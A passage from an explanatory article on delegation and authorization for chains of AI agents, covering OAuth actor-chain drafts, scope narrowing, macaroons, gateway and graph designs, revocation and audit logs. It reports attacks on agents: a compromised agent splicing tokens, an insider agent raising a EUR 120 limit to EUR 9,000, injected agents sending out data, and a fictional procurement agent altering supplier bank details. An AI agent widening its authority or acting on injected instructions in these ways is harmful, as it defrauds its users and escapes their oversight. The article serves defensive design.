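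Dissanayaka's plan was for the authorization server to make this decision at each hop, either by applying a policy or by asking the user. Listing every agent at the start would be impractical, since agents often discover which others they need while they work. But checking each hop adds a call to the authorization server, and an outage there would stop all delegation between agents. Comparing names can also cause problems, because a token may be intended for a service with many running copies, while the actor's credential identifies only one of them.

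Jeff Lombardo of AWS objected to making such checks mandatory. He argued that accepting an exchange is a risk decision for each authorization server, and that no single rule would suit every company. He supported more guidance and agreed that actor chains need a standard, but wanted that standard in a separate document. He also said nobody could expect every authorization server to require a chain, because a chain discloses past interactions as well as providing an audit trail.

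Lombardo also rejected the precedent Chhaya had cited, a critical 2025 flaw in Microsoft Entra. That flaw came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer they belonged to, so it wasn't an example of splicing. Chhaya conceded the point and asked only that the specification name the attacks so that developers would consider them. This is a modest request, since optional checks that would block the simplest splice already exist.

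### Three proposals for recording the chain

An actor profile from McGuinness gives the act claim a consistent structure. It requires each actor's entry to include the issuer or namespace in which the actor's name has meaning, because two companies might both have a "records-agent." It also recommends labeling each actor as, for example, a service or an AI agent. The issuer of the latest token signs the whole chain, and the profile adds no signatures for individual hops, so earlier entries are only as reliable as that issuer's checks.

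Two companion drafts by McGuinness would add evidence for each hop. In *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), the issuer that adds an actor also signs a receipt for that step, and each receipt links to the one before, so recipients don't have to rely only on the latest issuer. In the other draft, on actor proofs, each visible actor signs a statement confirming that it took part and naming the service it was calling.

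*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate list of delegation records alongside the act claim. Each record identifies the delegating agent, the agent that received the authority, and the time of delegation. The authorization server must sign every record, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too. The server can also pause an exchange and ask the user to approve it, for example when an agent delegates to another for the first time.

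This is the only one of the three that makes narrowing part of the protocol. Each delegation's scope must be the same as or narrower than the previous one's, and the last service validates both the signatures and the scopes. But a record may omit its scope, leaving the last service with only the final scope in the access token and nothing to compare it with. The records can also contain more detailed policies, but Liu and colleagues let each implementation decide how to compare them. Lists of permissions are easy to compare, but it can be hard to work out whether one program-like policy is stricter than another.

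Prasad and colleagues focus on the path and offer six versions of their actor chain. A company chooses between declared and verified versions. In the declared versions, the authorization server vouches for the chain. In the verified versions, each actor also signs a proof when it takes its step, and a running cryptographic record links the proofs. The company also chooses whether a token reveals every actor, a selection of them, or only the current one.

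| Proposal | Who signs | Who checks | What the last service sees | Rule on narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor profile | The issuer signs the whole token | The last service, which relies on the issuer for earlier hops | The actors that the issuer includes | None; local policy decides |
| Delegation chain | The authorization server signs each record, and preferably the delegating agent does too | The authorization server and the last service | Both agents and the time for each hop, with scope and policy if included | Each hop must be equal or narrower |
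| Verifiable actor chains, declared | The issuer signs the whole token | The last service, which relies on the issuer | All actors, some of them or only the current one | Outside its subject |
| Verifiable actor chains, verified | The issuer signs the token, and each actor signs its own step | Later participants and auditors | All actors, some of them or only the current one | Outside its subject |

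The choice of signer determines which attacker the evidence can expose. If the delegating agent signs, a corrupt authorization server can't invent a delegation on its own. But in the splicing example, the attacker is the delegating agent itself, the compromised triage agent, which would sign a delegation to the payroll agent. In the verified versions from Prasad and colleagues, the payroll agent would also have to sign its own step. That would stop an attacker who had only found the payroll agent's token in a log, but not one who controlled both agents.

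More evidence about the chain usually means less privacy. A company that wants its database to refuse role assignments from any request that passed through the triage agent needs a version of the chain that reveals that agent. A bank, however, might prefer to show each service in a payment process only its immediate caller. Prasad and colleagues note that showing only the current actor isn't enough for decisions that depend on the request's path.

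All three are individual proposals that the OAuth working group has not adopted. IETF drafts expire after six months unless their authors update them. The April version of the actor profile was set to expire on November 1, 2026, and the June versions of the delegation chain and the verifiable actor chains were set to expire on December 8 and December 17. Authors often revive expired drafts, so expiry doesn't mean that anyone has abandoned the work. But a company that wants to check a whole chain today has no settled format that it can expect others to support.

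The IETF-approved cross-domain method from Schwenkschuster and colleagues handles one boundary between two companies. It can be repeated at the next boundary, but it doesn't give the last company proof of the full path.

### A reimbursement limit rises from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026, *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*) built a chain at NTNU, a Norwegian university, to test these checks. A client asks a patient agent for a medical reimbursement. The patient agent calls a hospital agent, which validates the claim and calls an insurance agent for the final decision. All the medical data is synthetic.

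The researchers added protection in three layers. In the first, each caller signs a description of itself and its state. The second adds evidence that travels the whole chain and covers the path and the details of the authorization: the maximum amount, beneficiary, insurance coverage, treatment and permitted action. In the third, each agent also signs the request it sends. The evidence and the requests have separate one-time numbers, so an attacker can't reuse an old authorization by putting it in a newly signed request.

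Donno and colleagues then tried 15 attacks, including impersonating a sender, changing the amount, adding an agent to the path and replaying an old request. The prototype rejected 14. In the one that succeeded, they added permission to approve reimbursements to the scope that the patient agent passed to the hospital agent. The path check confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order, but it didn't compare each scope with the previous one to confirm that Scope(i+1) ⊆ Scope(i).

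This test covered only the path check. In the full system, an outsider would need the key that protects the evidence to make the same change. In a separate experiment, the researchers examined what an insider could do.

An HMAC, a checksum that requires a secret key, protected the evidence. All the agents that create or verify the evidence share that key, so any agent that can check an HMAC can also produce one. The hospital agent changed the maximum amount from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, recalculated the HMAC, and signed its request with its own key. The insurance agent accepted it. The HMAC proved that a holder of the shared key had produced the evidence, but not that the authorization was unchanged since the patient agent issued it.

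The full set of checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, and 5% of runs took more than about 13 milliseconds. That is negligible next to an agent's response time of several seconds. The payload grew from 513 bytes to 3.87 kilobytes, mostly because of the evidence passed along the chain. These times exclude network delay, and all the measurements come from one computer.

Donno and colleagues chose the attacks, and the checks respond to each in a predictable way, so 14 out of 15 isn't a detection rate. Every participant also knew the fixed path in advance, whereas real agents may choose whom to call as they work. The prototype kept its record of used one-time numbers only in memory, so restarting a program erased it. The researchers didn't test simultaneous copies of a request, or how to distribute and replace keys. Still, the two successful changes show separate gaps. Comparing scopes would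 have caught the added permission, but catching the raised limit also requires proof of what the original authorization said.

### Credentials that holders can only restrict

A macaroon is a credential that any holder can restrict but no holder can broaden. It also uses HMACs, but the agents don't share the original key. Suppose the insurance agent issues a macaroon for reimbursements and alone holds the key K. The patient agent adds a limit on the amount, and the hospital agent adds an expiry time:

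tag0 = HMAC(K, identifier)

tag1 = HMAC(tag0, "at most EUR 120")

tag2 = HMAC(tag1, "expires in five minutes")

The patient agent starts with tag0, uses it to compute tag1, and passes on only tag1 and the list of restrictions. The hospital agent can compute tag2 from tag1 but can't work backward to tag0, so it can't remove the limit of EUR 120. It could add a restriction of "at most EUR 9,000," but that wouldn't raise the limit, because the insurance agent requires every restriction to hold. The insurance agent recalculates the tags from K and rejects the macaroon if the last one doesn't match.

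Each added restriction can only remove operations, so the last service can check the subset rule without comparing scopes. This is close to the capability that Hardy, in 1988, wanted users to give the compiler.

But macaroons don't force anyone to add a restriction. If the patient agent had forwarded tag0 unchanged, the hospital agent would have had all the authority that the insurance agent issued. The patient agent can also keep tag0 and use it later, so its restriction limits the hospital agent but not the patient agent. A basic macaroon also doesn't identify who added each line, so the last service can tell whether authority narrowed but not who delegated to whom.

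Donno and colleagues also point to Lineage, a design in which the service that holds the data controls the delegation chain and enforces the narrowing of authority. Like macaroons, Lineage requires additional credentials, key management or policy enforcement.

### Describing authority precisely enough to compare

Any check of the subset rule depends on how precisely the scopes describe what an agent may do. With a scope as broad as "records.change," a chain can pass the check at every hop and still give an agent far more authority than its task needs.

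OAuth has a standard for structured requests, called Rich Authorization Requests, in which an agent can ask for something more exact:

```json
{
  "type": "record_change",
  "actions": ["change"],
  "identifier": "employee-4127",
  "field": "job_title"
}
```

Structured requests make narrowing more useful but harder to check. For a list of scopes, the server only has to confirm that everything in the new list was also in the old one. For a structured request, it needs a rule for each field. For example, the new amount must be no higher, the beneficiary must be the same, and a folder must be inside the one previously authorized. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that what counts as less authority differs between domains, so no general standard can define it. A hospital and a software company would each have to write their own definition.

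*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also points out that a structured request can describe a precise grant, and token exchange can record who received it, but neither calculates how the grant should narrow at the next hop. If the delegating agent's model decides this, text it has read can influence the decision.

### Infrastructure that computes each hop's scope

Muruaga's design, the Agentic Principal Chain, takes the decision away from the agents. A gateway sits between them and the services they call, and it holds a signed record of the authority for the current session. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegating agent's scope with the permissions of the receiving agent's role:

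S(agent i) = S(agent i−1) ⊓ S(role of agent i)

Each scope has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and the prohibited combinations of actions X. The ⊓ operation combines two scopes as follows:

S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)

A permission carries over only if both scopes contain it, while prohibitions accumulate, so an agent can't drop a restriction that applied to an earlier agent. The gateway calculates the resulting scope, so an agent can't widen it by producing persuasive text.

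The session also has a budget that limits things such as the number of delegations and irreversible actions. Each agent's count starts from what earlier agents have used, so delegating to a new agent doesn't reset it. Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can reach never increase from one hop to the next. An attacker who takes over an agent can do only the damage that the agent's position in the chain allows. In 99 test scenarios with two to eight hops, the implementation allowed or refused every request as expected.

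Like the intersection rule, this design would block Omar's request unless the triage agent's role is an upper limit that covers every permission the agent may pass on.

Ibrahim and Li, of Huawei, avoid this problem by checking the chain differently. They start from access control based on relationships, in which a system stores facts such as "Omar is an editor of this folder" as links in a graph and follows them to make decisions. They add links for delegations, agents' sessions and the areas in which each session may work. For a resource r, the set of people and agents with access becomes:

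Access(r) = Original(r) ∪ (InScope(r) ∩ Delegated(r))

Original(r) contains everyone who had access before the company introduced agents. InScope(r) contains the agents with an active session in an area that includes r. Delegated(r) contains the agents reachable through a chain of delegations from a person with access to r. To access r, an agent needs to be in both InScope(r) and Delegated(r).

When Omar delegates to the triage agent, which delegates to the records agent, the records agent can change the record if it has a session in the right area. The triage agent only connects the two and needs no permission over records. The company also keeps its existing rules for people, because the new rules are added to them. A delegation can have conditions, such as an expiry time, a maximum number of hops or approval from several people.

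Ibrahim and Li prove that the overlay preserves existing human access and that agents get access only under the conditions above. They measure the added processing time on large synthetic permission models, but not in a working company.

The formula doesn't compare each agent's scope with the previous agent's. Ibrahim and Li leave that ordering to whoever writes the policy, so the called agent could have a session in a wider area than its caller. The formula also identifies the agent but not whose request it is handling. If Omar has delegated to the records agent and Dana calls it at the same time, the formula alone would let the agent change the record. The company would need a condition that ties Omar's delegation to his request, or a separate agent identity for each user.

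Both designs let the last service rely on a central component instead of checking the chain itself. This works inside one company, as long as no agent can bypass the component. A supplier with its own systems would still need evidence it could verify, such as the signed records in the IETF proposals.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

Authority can narrow at every hop and still leave an agent with two permissions that are dangerous together. Jobs often require reading confidential files or emailing people outside the company, but an agent allowed to do both can send the files out. The two permissions may even belong to different agents, as in the experiment where one agent read a database of job applicants and another emailed their data to an attacker.

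An ordinary permission check misses this because it evaluates each action separately. The read is allowed, and so is the email. The harm depends on the order of the two actions and what data passed between them, neither of which appears in a token's scope.

This is the purpose of X, the list of prohibited combinations in Muruaga's scope. The gateway records which types of action the agents in a chain have already taken. If reading confidential data and sending external messages are a prohibited pair, the gateway blocks external messages once an agent in the chain has read confidential data. Some attacks avoid a prohibited pair by adding a step, such as reading a document, writing its contents elsewhere and sending that copy. To block these attacks, the gateway can prohibit sequences of three or more actions.

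Muruaga tested the design on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. To avoid depending on whether a model resisted an injection, the test inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. It covered 609 combinations of a task and an attack:

| Type of attack | Success without the design | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out data or money | 75% to 100%, depending on the tasks | 0% |
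| Deleting files or removing users | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Making unwanted changes | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The design also blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks in another collection, InjecAgent. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list of prohibitions, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, so the protection depends on how complete the list is. The lists for these tests had only three to nine pairs each, but Muruaga wrote them for known tools and attacks. A company writing its own list would have to anticipate combinations that nobody has tried yet.

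Prohibiting combinations also blocks legitimate work. Across 949 pairs of tasks and injections, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer user tasks when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and 13.9 points fewer when nobody could. Without approvals, the drop was largest for banking tasks, at 18.8 points. Under the same conditions, Progent, which uses policies for individual tools, also stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks. These results support checking actions outside the model, but they don't show that tracking combinations works better than carefully written tool policies.

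Muruaga's checks are much less effective against a single harmful action that the agent is allowed to take. In InjecAgent, 60.4% of such attacks still succeeded. Most of the attacks that got past the checks in AgentDojo used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event. A reimbursement of EUR 9,000 is the same type of action as one of EUR 120, so catching it requires a separate check on the amount. The record of earlier actions also covers only one session, so an attacker can avoid the prohibited pair by getting an agent to read a file in one session and send its contents in another.

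## What happens when the user has gone, and who answers for the result?

An on-behalf-of flow begins with a token the user got by signing in. When Dana asks the triage agent a question and waits for the answer, that token is a few minutes old, she can respond if the agent needs something else, and her permissions probably haven't changed. None of this is certain once an agent works without her.

If Dana schedules a summary of her tickets for every Monday at 6 a.m., she is present when she creates the schedule but not when the agent runs. If she starts a six-hour job, her first token may expire long before the job ends, and an agent making a new call in the fifth hour will need a valid credential to exchange. If a monitoring system opens a ticket at 3 a.m. and the triage agent responds, there is no user token because no user made a request.

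Even when a person triggers the event, the agent may have no user to act for. For example, a customer's email to the support address can start the agent, but the company hasn't authenticated the customer. Treating the sender's address as proof of identity would repeat the mistake behind BodySnatcher.

### Four ways to work without the user

The agent stores a refresh token after Dana signs in, which keeps the job under her authority. Microsoft Entra supports refresh tokens for background work, but the agent must also send a new exchange token that its blueprint obtained. Someone who steals only the refresh token therefore can't use it.

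The company then holds long-lived credentials for every employee who has scheduled a job, and Dana may forget that hers exists. NIST pointed out in August that companies often run short-lived agents without realizing that the agents' credentials should be just as short-lived. Refresh tokens also don't help with the 3 a.m. alert, because nobody signed in. Using some employee's stored token for it would be much like using the builder's login.

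The agent can instead use its own permissions, which an administrator grants. Microsoft tells developers to request a new access token after such a grant, because the old one doesn't include the new permission. By the same logic, a token issued before an administrator removes a permission may still contain it. The agent's own permissions don't depend on Dana, which suits the overnight ticket sorting but means her Monday summary could keep running after she leaves the company.

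Similarly, the company can disable an agent user account without affecting other agents, but the account doesn't change when Dana's job does.

The last option is to ask Dana again. Under an OpenID standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the authorization server can contact her on another device, such as her phone, and wait for her approval. Otsuka and colleagues object that this can't keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make. NIST compares too many approval requests to an attack in which criminals keep sending login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. It also warns that an agent that can ask users questions can ask for their passwords.

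| Option | Whose authority | When it lapses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | Dana's | When the token expires or someone revokes it | Needs an earlier sign-in, and may outlast the job |
| Agent's own permissions | The agent's | When an administrator removes them and existing tokens expire | Ignores what Dana may do |
| Agent user account | The account's | When an administrator disables it or removes its permissions, and existing tokens expire | Ignores what Dana may do |
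| Asking again | Dana's | When the newly approved token expires | The job waits for her, and she may approve without reading |

### Dana changes jobs at noon

Suppose Dana's job now includes keeping the sales team's directory entries up to date. She asks the triage agent to enter new office addresses for the people who have moved. The triage agent calls the records agent, which calls a directory agent, which changes the company directory. Each of these three hops has its own token, which identifies Dana as the subject and lasts an hour.

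At noon Dana moves to another department, and an administrator removes her permission to change the sales team's entries. The job is half finished.

| Hop | Issued | Expires | What the token still allows after noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent to records agent | 11:15 | 12:15 | Sending the records agent more work in Dana's name |
| Records agent to directory agent | 11:35 | 12:35 | Sending the directory agent more changes in Dana's name |
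| Directory agent to directory | 11:55 | 12:55 | Changing entries, if the directory relies on the token's scope |

If the directory looks up Dana's current permissions before every change, it refuses any further changes, even though all three tokens are still valid. If it relies on the scope alone, changes can continue until 12:55.

They can continue even longer if the authorization server keeps exchanging tokens without checking Dana's permissions. The records agent could exchange the first token at 12:14 for a new one that lasts until 13:14. The directory agent could exchange that one at 13:13 and go on changing entries until 14:13, more than two hours after Dana lost the permission. In general, for a chain of n tokens that each last L minutes:

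last possible change < time of removal + n × L

The limit is 3 p.m. with three one-hour tokens and 12:15 with three five-minute tokens. The server can prevent the extra time by never letting a new token outlast the one exchanged for it. In this example, all three tokens would then expire by 12:15.

A refresh token removes the limit, because the triage agent can use it to start a new chain at 4 p.m. or the following week. The server might check that Dana's account is still active, but that check would pass because she changed jobs without leaving the company, so the server has to check the specific permission she lost.

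Shorter token lifetimes are the simplest remedy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has published a design in which tokens last five minutes by default. An agent with a long task can renew its token before it expires, with the same or a narrower scope, but only a limited number of times. Renewal helps with Dana's transfer only if the server rechecks her permissions each time. It also means that even a brief server outage can interrupt a long job.

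With introspection, the directory checks with the authorization server that a token is still active before accepting it. If the server marked Dana's token inactive at noon, the directory would refuse the next change. This adds a call for each request, unless the directory stores the answer for a while, which brings back some of the delay in cutting off access. The company also has to connect its personnel system to the authorization server, or the server will have no record of Dana's move.

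With a revocation signal, the server notifies services when something changes, so they don't have to keep asking. The Cloud Security Alliance's design would let a company revoke a single token or all the tokens for an agent, a task or a delegation chain, and the revocation is supposed to spread in under 30 seconds. Revoking by task would suit Dana's case, because it would stop the directory job without interrupting her other work. But a service that misses the signal, or belongs to a supplier that never receives it, will accept the token until it expires.

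| Control | When changes to the directory stop | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, no other check | 12:55, or 14:13 with further exchanges | Nothing more |
| Five-minute tokens | Before 12:15, or by 12:05 if the server rechecks Dana at every exchange | Frequent renewals |
| Introspection | At the next change after the server marks the token inactive | A call to the server for each change |
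| Revocation signal | Within seconds, if it arrives | Services that receive the signal and act on it |
| Current permissions checked at the directory | At the next change | An up-to-date record of what Dana may do |

None of these controls reverses work that an agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may keep a stored copy of data after losing access to the source, and that a called agent can continue after the calling agent has changed its plan. Repeating a call is also risky because the agent may not know whether the first attempt succeeded. Only some people in the sales team's directory now have new addresses. If the company wants the rest of the job done, Dana's successor has to authorize it.

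### Revoking one delegation with VERA

Revoking a token leaves the underlying delegation in place, so an agent may be able to get another token. VERA, a proposal in Zhou and Zhang's survey, revokes the delegation itself. It represents delegations as a graph, with each edge connecting a principal to an agent it has authorized. A company can revoke a single edge, and an agent shared by several people keeps its access as long as at least one independent path to it remains valid.

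Suppose Omar has also delegated to the records agent, for a different job:

Dana → triage agent → records agent → directory agent

Omar → records agent

At noon the company revokes the edge from Dana to the triage agent. The triage agent now has no valid path from anyone, so it loses its delegated authority. The records agent still has a valid path from Omar and can continue his job. If the company couldn't revoke a single edge, it might have to disable the records agent for everyone or leave Dana's delegation active.

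As in Ibrahim and Li's overlay, each request must also be tied to the path that authorized it. Otherwise, the records agent could use Omar's authority to finish Dana's job.

Zhou and Zhang write that such systems depend on coordinated state and clear revocation rules, among other things. Every service that makes decisions needs the current graph or must query another service that has it. This is harder to arrange when part of the chain belongs to a supplier.

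### What did anyone agree to?

When an administrator approves an agent's permissions in advance, as Entra requires, the approval covers a kind of operation for many users and future requests. The administrator hasn't seen Dana's request, and Dana may not have seen the permissions. Dana has agreed to a goal, the company has agreed to a set of operations, and the agent chooses the steps afterward.

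Zhou and Zhang use the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, either by processing them locally or by sending them to an outside service. The report may be the same either way, but the second method gives the records to another organization. A user who asked for the report has not necessarily agreed to that, even if the assistant has permission to read every record and call the service.

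The same problem arises within a single permission. Suppose the sales team has 400 people, of whom 260 have moved to the new office. Before noon, Dana's token lets the agent change any of the 400 entries. If T is the set of changes the token permits and M is the set Dana meant, the risk lies in:

T − M

This set contains changes to the 140 people who haven't moved. If the agent misreads the list and gives those people the new address too, the token still has the right subject, audience and scope, and Dana's permissions cover every change. Only Dana could know that the agent has misunderstood her, and she has left it to work alone.

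Otsuka and colleagues call this semantic intent verification and argue that no current technology or regulation solves it. A credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. They conclude that more engineering won't be enough and that the problem needs basic research.

That conclusion seems too strong for jobs whose steps someone can list beforehand. In SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, a user approves a description of an operation, written in a standard format. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out the operation only if it matches the description. If Dana had approved 260 specific changes this way, the agent could not have added the other 140. But the agent would have had to finish the list before starting work, and Dana would have had to read it carefully.

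Many jobs don't allow that. If Omar asks an agent to find out why the payroll export failed and fix it, nobody can list the changes until the agent has investigated. The argument from Otsuka and colleagues is more convincing here. A company can limit which systems the agent may touch and ask Omar about the riskiest steps, but the token still won't describe the repair he had in mind.

Consent can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message waiting to be sent after the user has withdrawn approval or the recipient's contact details have changed. If the agent checks only when it prepares the message, it may send a message nobody wants sent anymore. It has to check again just before sending.

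### What an investigator can reconstruct

Suppose the directory relied on the token's scope, and at 12:40 the directory agent changed entry 318, which belongs to someone who hadn't moved. The directory's log would contain one of these lines, depending on the credential:

```text
Impersonation:   12:40  subject=dana           actor=none
Delegation:      12:40  subject=dana           actor=directory-agent
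                        earlier=records-agent, triage-agent
Shared account:  12:40  subject=directory-svc  actor=none
```

With impersonation, an investigator would begin with Dana. They would find that she had lost the permission 40 minutes earlier, and might suspect her of using an old session to change her former colleagues' records. Dana could say that an agent did it, but the investigator could not tell from this log whether that was true.

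With delegation, the investigator knows from the start that the directory agent made the change. If the company's server nests earlier actors in the token, the investigator can also trace the request back to the triage agent, then ask for that agent's records and find Dana's original request.

With the shared account, the investigator has to compare times across several logs to work out which program used the account at 12:40 and what it was doing. If two agents were using it in the same minute, the investigator may still be unable to tell.

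| Question | Impersonation | Delegation | Shared account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose authority did the change use? | Dana's | Dana's | The account's |
| Did an agent make the change? | The entry doesn't show it | Yes, the directory agent | Probably, but not which one |
| Which agents handled the request earlier? | Unknown | The records and triage agents, if the token lists them | Unknown |
| Did the person still have permission? | The investigator can check Dana's | The investigator can check Dana's | Nobody to check |
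| Did Dana ask for this change? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as principals with their own identities. Such a key leaves much the same record as a shared account.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a fictional procurement agent that uses an existing service account with broad permissions. After two weeks, auditors find orders that break the company's spending rules, contracts renewed at old prices and altered supplier bank details. The evidence consists of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which is enough alone to explain what happened. These problems follow from the design, since the agent runs unattended, with no user to name, and the account doesn't identify the agent either.

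Even with the delegation entry, an investigator can't answer the last question in the table, whether Dana asked for entry 318 to change. They also need her original words, what the agent read, the plan it made, and a shared identifier that links those records to the directory's log. Without the text the agent read, they could mistake an injected instruction for Dana's own. The people who need these records must also be able to see them. In the Connected Agents demonstration, the email agent's owner could not see them.

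Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for records that separate human intent from agent execution. They also want organizations to be able to review the limits of each delegation and the context of each transaction. A log of access tokens cannot meet this standard.

An investigator also has to know that nobody has changed the log. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a value computed from the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks every link after it. The Cloud Security Alliance's design keeps such a log of operations on credentials, which would show when the server issued Dana's tokens and whether anyone revoked them. But if the agent impersonated Dana, an unaltered log could still attribute the agent's change to Dana.

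### What NIST has asked for

NIST's cybersecurity center is planning a project on these problems. In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how a company could link an action to a person's authorization. They also asked how to revoke an agent's keys, and how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.

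The concept paper answers none of these questions. It lists standards that the project might use, two of which are relevant to Dana's transfer. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) could create, update and revoke agents' identities across several systems. Next Generation Access Control represents permissions as a graph and can update them in response to an event, such as a change of job. The project is meant to produce a practice guide, with working examples built in the center's laboratory from products that companies can already buy.

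The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The center has since published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still lists the project as soliciting comments. The center now plans to release material and review feedback continuously instead of setting a deadline for each document.

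NIST's August statement is firmer, although it is a blog post. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. One reason is non-repudiation, which means having enough evidence that a person can't credibly deny an action. If agents impersonate Dana, she could deny changing entry 318, because the log entry would be the same whether she or an agent had made the change. NIST considers non-repudiation especially important for financial transactions and health information.

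The post also warns that frequent approval requests can weaken the evidence they are supposed to provide. If Dana approves everything without reading it, the record proves only that she pressed a button, not that she understood the change. NIST mentions having the user approve a plan before the agent starts as one way to reduce the number of requests. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on October 27.

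The most finished of these documents, NIST's (2026) final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, covers tokens in general. The guidelines were published on September 15 and appear to be the completed version of a draft that NIST's August post recommended. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they advise government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. This advice applies to Dana's tokens too, but following it wouldn't show what she meant an agent to do with them.

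### Guidance and binding rules

None of these NIST documents requires a private company to do anything. The concept paper is a draft open for comment, the two posts describe what NIST considers good practice, and the token guidelines are recommendations. Under the concept paper, each organization is still responsible for assessing its own risks before it adopts any measure.

Another NIST project may have more force within the US government. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, NIST is writing versions of its SP 800-53 security controls for AI systems, and two of the five planned use cases cover single agents and groups of agents. Federal agencies must base their security controls on SP 800-53, so the new versions could affect what they require of agents and suppliers. Private companies could ignore the new versions unless a contract or regulator required compliance.

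The law on responsibility is less developed than the technical guidance. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't specify who is responsible when an agent acts outside its mandate. The United States had no federal law on AI identity, and Japan's AI Promotion Act imposed no binding obligations. Existing contract, employment and negligence law may still apply, but it wasn't written for chains of agents.

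An agent isn't a legal person, so it can't answer for the result. If the wrong address on entry 318 sends a confidential letter to a stranger, responsibility could fall on Dana, on the company or on whoever supplied the directory agent. The best of the three log entries identifies Dana and the agents, but not the administrator who approved the agents' permissions or whoever decided that their tokens should last an hour.
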